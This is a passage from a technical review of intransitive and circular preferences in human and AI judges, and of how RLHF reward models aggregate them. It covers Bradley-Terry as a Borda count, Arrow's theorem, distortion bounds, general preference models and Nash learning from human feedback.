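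Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, thought that earlier researchers had been using the wrong gambles. They started from a mathematical paradox about investments. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A earns more than B with probability 2/3, B earns more than C with probability 2/3, and C earns more than A with probability 5/9. A fund manager who gets a bonus for picking the better performer of two portfolios should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

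They used this structure to design ten sets of three lotteries, and 100 students chose between every pair in each set twice, for real money. On average, 26.5% of the sets of choices were cyclic. In a control set of more ordinary lotteries, the figure was 6%.

The strongest result came from three lotteries with equally likely outcomes. The first paid £15, £15 or £3, the second always paid £10, and the third paid £27, £5 or £5. The most common pattern was to prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Of 200 sets of choices, 119 (about 60%) were cyclic, and 26 students repeated exactly the same cycle. According to Butler and Pogrebna, random mistakes around a fixed ranking can produce cycles at most 25% of the time, and drawing a new transitive ranking for each choice can produce them at most about 30% of the time. On average, the three preferences in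 the most common cycle were chosen 71.5%, 64.5% and 73% of the time. These shares add up to 2.09, slightly more than the maximum of 2 that a mixture of transitive rankings allows.

Students who answered more consistently also produced more cycles, the opposite of what one would expect if carelessness caused them. This is good evidence that some people really have circular preferences, but poor evidence of how often these arise in ordinary choices. Butler and Pogrebna chose the lotteries to produce cycles, and had already found that 19 of 27 people in a pilot cycled on the strongest set. Changing a few of that set's payoffs reduced the number of cyclic sets from 119 to 42.

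### Threshold or gradual trade-off

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reexamined Tversky's data and four replications to ask which process causes the cycles. If people ignore small differences in the chance of winning and switch rules once the difference reaches a threshold, their preference for the higher payoff should drop suddenly as the gambles get further apart. If they weigh differences in chance against differences in payoff, it should decline gradually. Subject 1 chose the higher payoff an average of 81% of the time when the gambles were one step apart, and 65%, 43% and 15% of the time at two, three and four steps, which looks gradual.

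For about 20% of all participants, the gradual model was consistent with violations of transitivity and fitted significantly better than the threshold model. For two thirds of the participants for whom predictions were possible, one of the two models predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity and fitted best.

Ranyard and colleagues also describe a 2014 analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober that reached a different conclusion about Tversky's students. It compared the triangle inequalities with a model that allows any choice probabilities, and found strong evidence against the inequalities for three of the eight students, including Subject 1. The earlier test had checked only whether Subject 1's choices would be surprising if the inequalities held, and choices that are unsurprising under one hypothesis can still be evidence for another. Across the four replications, similar comparisons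 found strong evidence against the inequalities for about a quarter of participants.

So a minority of people probably make circular choices with these gambles, while most people's choices are compatible with transitive preferences. If evaluators make circular choices because they switch criteria, developers should be able to get more consistent answers by telling them which criterion to use. If the cycles come from how evaluators weigh differences, clearer instructions or requests to pay more attention may not help.

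### Few measurements on chatbot responses

Hardly anyone seems to have measured how often one person's comparisons of language model responses form a cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on reward models trained with human and AI labels, describes human preferences as "often intransitive". It attributes this to near ties, subjective tasks and disagreement between groups of annotators, but disagreement between groups is not evidence that any one person's preferences are intransitive. The paper reports agreement rates to show that its labelling method improves consistency, but these rates do not measure how often cycles occur.

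Measuring how often a person's choices are intransitive would be simple. The same person would compare responses A and B, B and C, and A and C for the same prompt, preferably twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using such triples to check individual annotators, instead of repeating identical questions. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't contain these triples.

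Some research on circular preferences uses artificial data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles from UltraFeedback scores by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on a third quality. These cycles can test whether a model can learn circular preferences, but they aren't evidence that any person has them.

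The gamble experiments are therefore the best available evidence on individuals, though they could understate or overstate how often one person's choices between responses form a cycle. Responses differ in more ways than gambles do, which gives evaluators more opportunities to switch criteria. But in many pairs one response is better in nearly every respect, and those pairs are unlikely to be part of a cycle.

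### Cycle rates in AI judges

AI judges are easier to test because researchers can ask them thousands of questions cheaply. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare every pair of eight summaries for each of 30 documents. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested a small Llama model on UltraFeedback responses.

| Source | Judge | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
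| Gupta and Kumar (coherence of summaries) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (UltraFeedback) | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. All these judges do better than that, but their rates can't be compared directly with each other, because the tasks differ and researchers don't always count the same thing. *TrustJudge* (2025), for instance, also counts cases where a judge calls A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but not A and C. All the judges in the table are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may produce fewer cycles, since weaker judges tend to produce more.

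Gupta and Kumar emphasise that the problem is wider than the low averages suggest, since between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. These figures overstate the problem, because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a 1% rate would put a cycle in many documents. A single mistake can also create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one verdict creates six. However, the rate of cycles varied widely between documents. On one document, 30% of Mistral Small's triples were cyclic, which is more than random guessing would produce on average.

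Cycles were most widespread for fluency and factual consistency. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had little basis for choosing between them on fluency. Gupta and Kumar tried reversing as few verdicts as possible to remove the cycles, but the resulting rankings did not agree with human rankings any better overall.

A judge with few cycles isn't necessarily reliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge could choose a random ranking at the start of each run and stick to it, which would produce no cycles but different results between runs. They asked three small models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. A Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. A Qwen model had the most on three of them, yet its rankings were the most similar from one run to the next on all four.

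Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, whereas in their Bradley-Terry simulation it fell towards zero. They treat this as a difference between real judges and the formula, but it may have more to do with how the test was designed. Their smaller sets of cases were random samples from the full set, so the expected share of cyclic triples would be the same at every size for any judge. In the simulation, adding items widened the range of quality, which made most comparisons easier.

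### Several orderings in one model

A language model could produce cycles in the same way as the advisor with three classrooms. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers repeated each comparison with four prompts and with the items in both orders.

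Researchers first checked whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. If it could, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time, so a model can break the stricter condition without having cyclic preferences. The models broke the stricter condition more often than a single noisy ranking would predict, even when the prompt and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

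Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings. In this model, each answer follows one of the rankings, drawn at random, with some extra noise. In most cases the mixture predicted comparisons left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

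Many of the apparent cycles may therefore come from averaging over several consistent rankings. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas failed the test for a single ranking even though the mixture ended up with only one. According to the paper, errors shared between related comparisons could also look like extra rankings. None of the items were chatbot responses, so the result may not apply to AI judges in preference training.

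The extra rankings do not always represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so the rankings reflect confusion about a fact.

This complicates the usual practice of treating cycles as errors. *ELSPR* (2025), for example, removes comparisons that do not fit a reconstructed ranking from an AI judge's training data. Filtering out contradictory claims about Denver's population would probably improve a judge. But if a judge sometimes puts accuracy first and sometimes warmth, the same filter could remove one of two reasonable views about what makes a good answer.

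## Pooling comparisons from many people

Suppose three evaluators each have a firm ranking of the answers in the running example. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority preferences go in a circle. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in the 1780s. As with the earlier cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward.

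Developers usually think of a reward model as an estimate of how good responses are. When evaluators want different things, training also determines whose preferences prevail, which makes the loss function a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that studies reward models this way, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision.

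People can disagree without producing a cycle. The three answers lie on a line from A to C, along which accuracy falls and warmth rises. Someone who has a favourite point on that line, and likes answers less the further they are from it, will never rank B last, because B is in the middle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot form a cycle if everyone's preferences have this shape. The third evaluator's preferences do not have it, since this evaluator ranks B last, perhaps because B's moderate warmth sounds insincere.

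### Arrow's theorem

Other rules besides majority voting have this kind of problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about all rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) introduces the theorem to AI researchers. The theorem's conditions are as follows.

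- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone places C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions. The fourth is his version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce's axiom about the odds of choosing one option over another often has the same name, but it concerns choice probabilities rather than collective rankings.

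Every way of training on many people's preferences therefore gives up at least one condition.

| Training choice | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Fit one reward per response to everyone's comparisons | Independence |
| Keep only the majority's choice on each pair, then fit rewards | Independence |
| Learn who wins each pair, without a single reward | Transitivity |
| Let one AI judge with a consistent ranking label every pair | No dictator |
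| Hire only evaluators who already agree on what matters | Any combination of rankings |

The three evaluators above show how the first two choices give up independence. If the developers had collected only A and B, A would have won by two votes to one and received the higher reward. Adding C makes the rewards equal, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's suggestive rather than decisive for RLHF. One reason for caution is that Arrow's theorem assumes each voter ranks every option, whereas a reward model learns from a few comparisons by a few people and then has to score responses that none of them saw.

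### The response with the most wins

Suppose five evaluators each judge every pair of answers. Three care mainly about accuracy and rank the answers A, B, C. The other two want a balance and dislike coldness most, so they rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Votes | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% for A | 42% for A |
| A against C | 60% for A | 78% for A |
| B against C | 100% for B | 82% for B |

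A beats each rival by a majority, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But B wins seven individual comparisons, while A wins six and C wins two. The fitted rewards are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so reinforcement learning will favour B. Without the comparisons involving C, A would have received a higher reward than B.

The fit ranks responses by wins because, as in the earlier examples, each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Raising a response's reward while the others stay fixed raises its predicted share of wins against the whole set. The same rising curve relates reward to predicted wins for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. Ranking by wins is the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo,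 who published it in 1929.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the evaluator's identity, the time of day, random errors of judgement, and which of two sets of instructions the evaluator received. They prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count over all such context, so the result also covers a single evaluator who cares about accuracy in the morning and tone in the afternoon. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any response any reward.

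When some responses appear more often than others, the fit counts wins against them more heavily. In the five-evaluator example, suppose the developers draw both responses in each pair at random from a language model's output. B gets the top reward if more than a fifth of the output is answers like C, and A gets it if less than a fifth is. The winner depends on what the language model tends to write, even though the evaluators' opinions are the same. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies can still shift the rewards of other responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a requirement that adding a near-copy should barely change any reward, and researchers have found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss that meets it.

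Borda count also gives evaluators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three who favour A pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, then A would have six wins, C five and B four. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but people who vote on a public website or who want a chatbot to share their politics might.

B may still be the right choice, since two of the five evaluators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. That may be what a developer wants for medical advice, but it could make fiction bland. Developers who use the standard loss are choosing Borda count, often without knowing it.

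Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some evaluators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time. The figure was 3.7% after training on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% after training on both. Almost any way of pooling would produce a figure between the other two, so this result is evidence that pooling hides a conflict, but not that pooling follows Borda count in particular.

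They also trained models that output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, judging responses by the low end of the range instead of the average cut the figure from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This suggests that a reward model can learn where its evaluators disagree even when nobody recorded which instructions each one had.

### Axioms for reward learning

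In social choice theory, an axiom is a property that a good voting rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two main axioms.

Pareto optimality, the third of Arrow's conditions, requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices on all pairs fit together into one ranking.

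The five-evaluator example violates the second axiom. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the ranking should be A, B, C, but Bradley-Terry puts B first. Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality if everyone judges every pair and each response can have any reward. If everyone prefers one response to another, the first also does at least as well against every third response, so it wins more comparisons overall.

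Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry can fail both axioms when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. In their example, three responses have two features, x and y, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A larger group values x and y equally, while a smaller group wants as little x as possible and doesn't care about y. The larger group ranks the responses in the order listed, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse.

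The best fit gives x a positive weight and y a weight of zero, so the rewards of the three responses are equally spaced. The researchers then add a near-copy of each response, which hardly changes the weights. The copy of (0, 0) has slightly less x and somewhat more y, so both groups prefer it to the original. But the reward ignores y and rises with x, so the copy gets a lower reward than the original. The disputed comparisons determine the weights, and the responses in the one comparison everyone agrees on differ too little to change them much.

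A more flexible reward model does not necessarily avoid this. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its weights. Their voters are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people, so a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. They argue that Pareto optimality matters more when the voters are principles, because a few principles will agree about a pair of responses more often than a large crowd will.

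These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. The counterexamples also get larger as the model becomes more flexible. The one for polynomials of degree 2 uses eight responses, and the one for degree 10 uses 112.

Both papers offer remedies. Ge and colleagues designed a rule based on how many rivals each response beats by majority, with the constraint that a unanimous preference always stands. The rule satisfies both axioms but would replace the usual loss. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the loss and change the data. With linear rewards and under suitable assumptions, Pareto optimality holds if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Real responses are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and even if they were, pairwise majority consistency could still fail.

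### One label per pair

RLHF works fairly well in practice, which is surprising if its voting rule is so poor. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that the problem mostly disappears because developers rarely pay two people to judge the same pair. If each pair has only one label, every vote share is 0% or 100%. A response's wins then equal the number of rivals it beats, so a response that beats every rival has the most wins. Under this assumption, Bradley-Terry satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always gives a Condorcet winner the highest reward. It still fails Pareto optimality, because a single label counts as unanimous and the labels can form a cycle.

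The proof is correct, but the majority it refers to is the one person who labels each pair. If that person is chosen at random from the five evaluators for each pair, A beats both rivals only 36% of the time, B beats both 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. The fit follows the labels it gets, but those labels often differ from the group's majority.

The argument also treats each prompt separately, whereas a reward model estimates vote shares from similar pairs across the whole dataset. If 60% of evaluators prefer accurate answers like A to balanced ones like B, the model learns a share close to 60%, and the Borda result becomes relevant again.

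Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, a result of keeping labelling costs down. For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend replacing the votes with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat by majority. In the five-evaluator example, it gives the order A, B, C. The rule satisfies both axioms above if every evaluator provides a complete ranking and the reward model can give any response any reward. Many developers already label pairs this way, though this discards the size of the majority.

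### How likely cycles are

Many of these worries would matter less if Condorcet cycles were rare. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a set of rewards can match the majority's choice on every pair of responses if and only if there is no cycle. They also show that with three or more evaluators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows.

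Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If three people each rank three responses at random, a cycle occurs only when the second person's ranking is one of the two rotations of the first's and the third person's is the other, which has a 1 in 18 chance. With hundreds of responses, there are so many triples that at least one cycle is almost certain. That cycle might involve only bad responses, but Liu and colleagues also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely. With three evaluators, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

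These results depend on how opinions vary. The simplest assumption is that all rankings are equally likely, which would mean that people have no shared idea of a good answer. The Luce model is more general and gives each response a strength. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to strength, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. Some responses can be more popular than others, but the result about Condorcet winners requires the strengths to stay within fixed limits. If preferences have the shape Black described, cycles never occur, however many responses there are.

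The Luce model also makes the result less damaging to reward models than it sounds. Someone who builds a ranking this way puts A above B with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives, so a reward model could match the vote shares of the whole population exactly. In the Luce model, the cycles arise because a few people's rankings are a noisy sample, so they do not show that the population's preferences are circular.

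A better estimate would require many people to rank the same set of chatbot responses. Until someone collects those rankings, it is hard to say how common cycles are in the preferences that developers care about.

### What the reward model can tell apart

Social choice theory usually treats the options as a fixed list. A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and can give two responses different rewards only if their representations differ. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that this turns the impossibility into a tradeoff.

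The reward model's avoidable loss can be divided into two parts. One is the information lost when the representation treats different responses as the same, and the other is the loss from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals preference cycles that a coarser one averages away.

In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. A representation that cannot distinguish the first response from the third hides the cycle, because the second response beats the merged pair half the time. The cycle reappears when the representation can distinguish all three. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, the first part of the loss fell as the representation grew, while the second part rose.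 The total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

If a detailed representation keeps all the information in a coarse one, it can reproduce any rewards that the coarse one allows, so its best possible loss can't be higher. In the three-response example, the best total loss is the same for both, and only its label changes. The intermediate minimum therefore probably reflects how well the rewards were fitted rather than an advantage of coarser representations. Evaluators still disagree under a coarse representation, but the reward model can't detect it.

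### What the order leaves out

Even a perfect record of who prefers what may not identify the response that does the most good, because comparisons do not directly record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A minority needs the information badly. If the developers train on everyone's comparisons, the chatbot will mention the grant less often, even though mentioning it would do more good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

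The same problem arises with the five evaluators. Suppose we could measure how much each answer benefits each person on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Three evaluators (A, B, C) | Two evaluators (B, C, A) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A 1, B 0.2, C 0 | B 0.3, C 0.1, A 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Case 2 | A 0.6, B 0.5, C 0 | B 1, C 0.5, A 0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

If people always choose what benefits them more, both cases produce the same votes. A rule that picks B loses more than half the possible benefit in the first case, and a rule that picks A loses almost half in the second. Distortion measures this loss as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost.

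Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion for people who disagree and choose with some randomness. Each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry formula based on how much they benefit from each response, and a number β sets how decisive they are. When β is 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one response and none from the other chooses the beneficial one 99.3% of the time.

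This randomness helps, because people who care little choose less consistently. But the S-shaped curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so strong preferences count for too little. When β is 5, a preference of strength 1 raises the chance of choosing a response 49 percentage points above 50%. A preference of strength 0.01 raises it about 1.25 points, which is 2.5 times as much per unit of strength. A majority that barely cares can therefore balance a minority that cares intensely, leaving the vote split evenly on every comparison.

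From this example, Gölz and colleagues derive a minimum distortion for any method that gets one comparison per person:

minimum distortion = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When β is 5, the minimum distortion is about 2.5. The distortion of RLHF is higher than this minimum but no more than its square, or about 6.4. A method based on Nash equilibria, which does not use a single reward, achieves the minimum.

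The guarantee for RLHF fails once developers add the usual penalty for moving far from the original language model. Suppose people compare responses A, B and C, and most comparisons involve C, which the original model almost never writes. The fitted reward will mainly reflect how A and B do against C, and may rank A and B in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the language model from switching to C, so training depends on the ranking of A and B, which is the less reliable part of the reward. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

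That example requires the compared responses to come from a very different distribution than the language model's own output. But developers often sample the responses from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Their figures are also worst cases, so they don't measure how much benefit a typical chatbot loses.

### Queries as voters

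Comparisons can leave out too much information even when all evaluators agree and never make mistakes. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) reaches this conclusion by treating users' queries as voters. The candidates are the strategies a language model can use to answer them, such as replying at once or checking each step. A query counts as preferring whichever strategy answers it better.

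A vote is necessary because the model cannot always identify which strategy a query needs. If it cannot distinguish three queries, it has to treat them alike. The following example has the same structure as one in the paper, but the numbers for the quality of each answer are illustrative.

| Query | Quick strategy | Careful strategy | Specialised strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
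| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |

The careful strategy has the highest total but is not the best for any single query. The quick strategy beats it on two of the three queries and has the higher Borda count, so RLHF picks the quick one. A different voting rule would not solve the problem, because every comparison would have the same result if the careful strategy scored 0.1 on each query, for a total of only 0.3.

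Zhao and colleagues prove that for any language model and any way of training it on comparisons, some measure of quality exists for which the distortion is at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if developers can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training. The bound of Gölz and colleagues does not grow this way because their evaluators choose partly at random, which reveals something about how much they care, whereas error-free choices reveal only the order of their preferences.

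The analogy assumes that training after the initial stage can only change which existing strategy the model uses for a query. It also assumes that there are far more possible queries than strategies, and far more than the model can tell apart, and that quality is a number that can be added up across queries. The first assumption is a simplification that the paper supports with evidence from 2025, and later training methods may not fit it. Nobody knows how to count a language model's strategies, so the bound cannot be calculated for any real system.

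A small experiment suggests that the problem can occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues found two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. One answer in each pair included backtracking, where the model goes back to check or correct its work. Asked to choose between them as an annotator, Gemini 2.0 Pro preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. On any one question this is reasonable, since both answers are correct and one is shorter. But over many questions, such choices would train a model not to check its work, which would hurt it on questions where checking matters. The experiment used an AI judge from an earlier generation, so it is weak evidence about human annotators.

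Developers could tell evaluators to reward checking, but only if they already know it helps. They could also ask evaluators to call two responses tied unless one is much better, which works best when success is nearly all-or-nothing. The most general remedy that Zhao and colleagues discuss is to add a few questions about how large a benefit is. An existing voting rule keeps distortion below a fixed limit if the number of these questions grows very slowly, with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. That guarantee requires answers that measure benefit on a common scale, and it is not obvious that people's ratings do.

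## Reward models that allow circular preferences

A reward model that gives each response a single number cannot represent a cycle, no matter how much data it learns from. A preference model reads two responses together and predicts the chance that the first would win, so it can learn that A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. But it has to read every pair separately, and its prediction may change when the two responses swap places.

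### Two numbers per response

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a cheaper method, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Their General Preference Model reads each response once and gives it a vector, or list of numbers. The smallest version uses two numbers, x and y, which define an arrow on a flat surface. The model scores a pair with this formula:

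score(A over B) = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

Swapping responses A and B changes only the sign of the score, a property called antisymmetry, so their order can't affect which one is preferred. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

If every arrow has length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from A's arrow to B's, measured anticlockwise. A response beats any other whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three responses with arrows 120 degrees apart therefore form a perfect cycle.

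| Response | x | y | Beats | Score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | B | 0.87 | 70% |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | C | 0.87 | 70% |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | A | 0.87 | 70% |

This is almost exactly the 70% cycle that the Bradley-Terry model could only fit with three equal rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this model. If y is 1 for every response and x is the reward, the formula reduces to the difference between two rewards. All the arrows then point into the same half of the plane, so they can't go all the way round to form a cycle.

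Longer vectors add more circles, and the model sums the scores from all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any set of win rates if each response's vector has twice as many numbers as there are responses. In their tests, they used vectors of two to eight numbers.

### Where the test cycles came from

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on four small datasets of cycles. It predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. A ranking of three responses can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so no model that uses a single scale could have scored above 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry scores were close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues liken the result to random guessing. The test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, so the perfect score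 is evidence that the model can fit cycles, but only weak evidence that it can predict them for unfamiliar prompts.

The researchers built these cycles from UltraFeedback's AI-generated scores for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They decided each comparison on a single quality and recorded the winner as the better response overall. No person or AI judge had expressed these circular preferences. If the data had also recorded which quality decided each comparison, three ordinary rewards, one per quality, could have fitted all of it.

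The paper argues that cycles can also occur when the criteria stay the same, and gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, about an arts centre in Mississippi. It suggests that some evaluators might prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, while others might prefer C to A because C is more thorough. This is disagreement between evaluators, and the paper reports no votes from them. The four scores for each answer add up to 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, which ranks them C, A, B without a cycle.

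On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model averaged 82.3% accuracy and Bradley-Terry averaged 74.9% when both started from the small Gemma 2B model. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 91.9% and 90.6%. Each RewardBench question compares only two responses, which can't form a cycle, so these gains probably come from something other than allowing circular preferences, such as a more flexible final layer.

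Zhang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with each kind of model, and an AI judge compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. They ran 12 comparisons, covering two training methods, two sizes of preference model and three rounds of training. The chatbot trained with the General Preference Model had the higher win rate in all 12. But it also wrote longer answers, in one case 65% longer than those of the Bradley-Terry version. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and after a correction for length it was ahead in only two comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the General Preference Model may prefer answers that cover more aspects of a question. The results fit that explanation and a plain preference for length equally well.

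### A strategy that no rival beats

A preference model can predict that C beats A, but it doesn't determine which response a chatbot should give. If the chatbot always gives A, a rival that always gives C will beat it 70% of the time. A chatbot that always gives B or always gives C has the same problem.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the choice as a game. Two players each pick a strategy, meaning a probability for every possible response, and evaluators compare the responses they produce. The goal is the strategy whose worst win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

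best strategy = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

When both players use this strategy, neither can gain by changing strategy, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. A player can always copy its rival and win half the time, so the best strategy wins at least half the time on average.

In the 70% cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving each response. Against a rival that always gives A, the win rate is

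0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c = 0.5 + 0.2(c − b)

This is at least 50% only if c is at least as large as b. Against a rival that always gives B, a must be at least as large as c, and against one that always gives C, b must be at least as large as a. All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal, so the solution is to give each response a third of the time.

When the margins differ, the result is less obvious. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The Nash strategy gives A 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%. C gets the largest share even though A wins the most votes overall. A beats B so heavily and loses to C so narrowly that the mixture needs four times as much C as B to win half the time against A.

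Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. A maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability of being elected, chosen so that no other lottery beats it by majority on average. If one candidate beats every other, the lottery always elects that candidate. In the earlier example with five evaluators, it would always choose A, whereas Bradley-Terry gave B the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of a response only divides that response's probability between the copies and leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. The drawback is that chance decides between responses in a cycle, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

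Munos and colleagues consider this an advantage when people disagree. In their example, three groups' preferences produce a majority cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a chatbot trained to maximise a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the first response. If they make up 34%, 33% and 33%, it always gives the second. The Nash strategy barely changes, giving the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time in the first case and 33%, 33% and 34% in the second.

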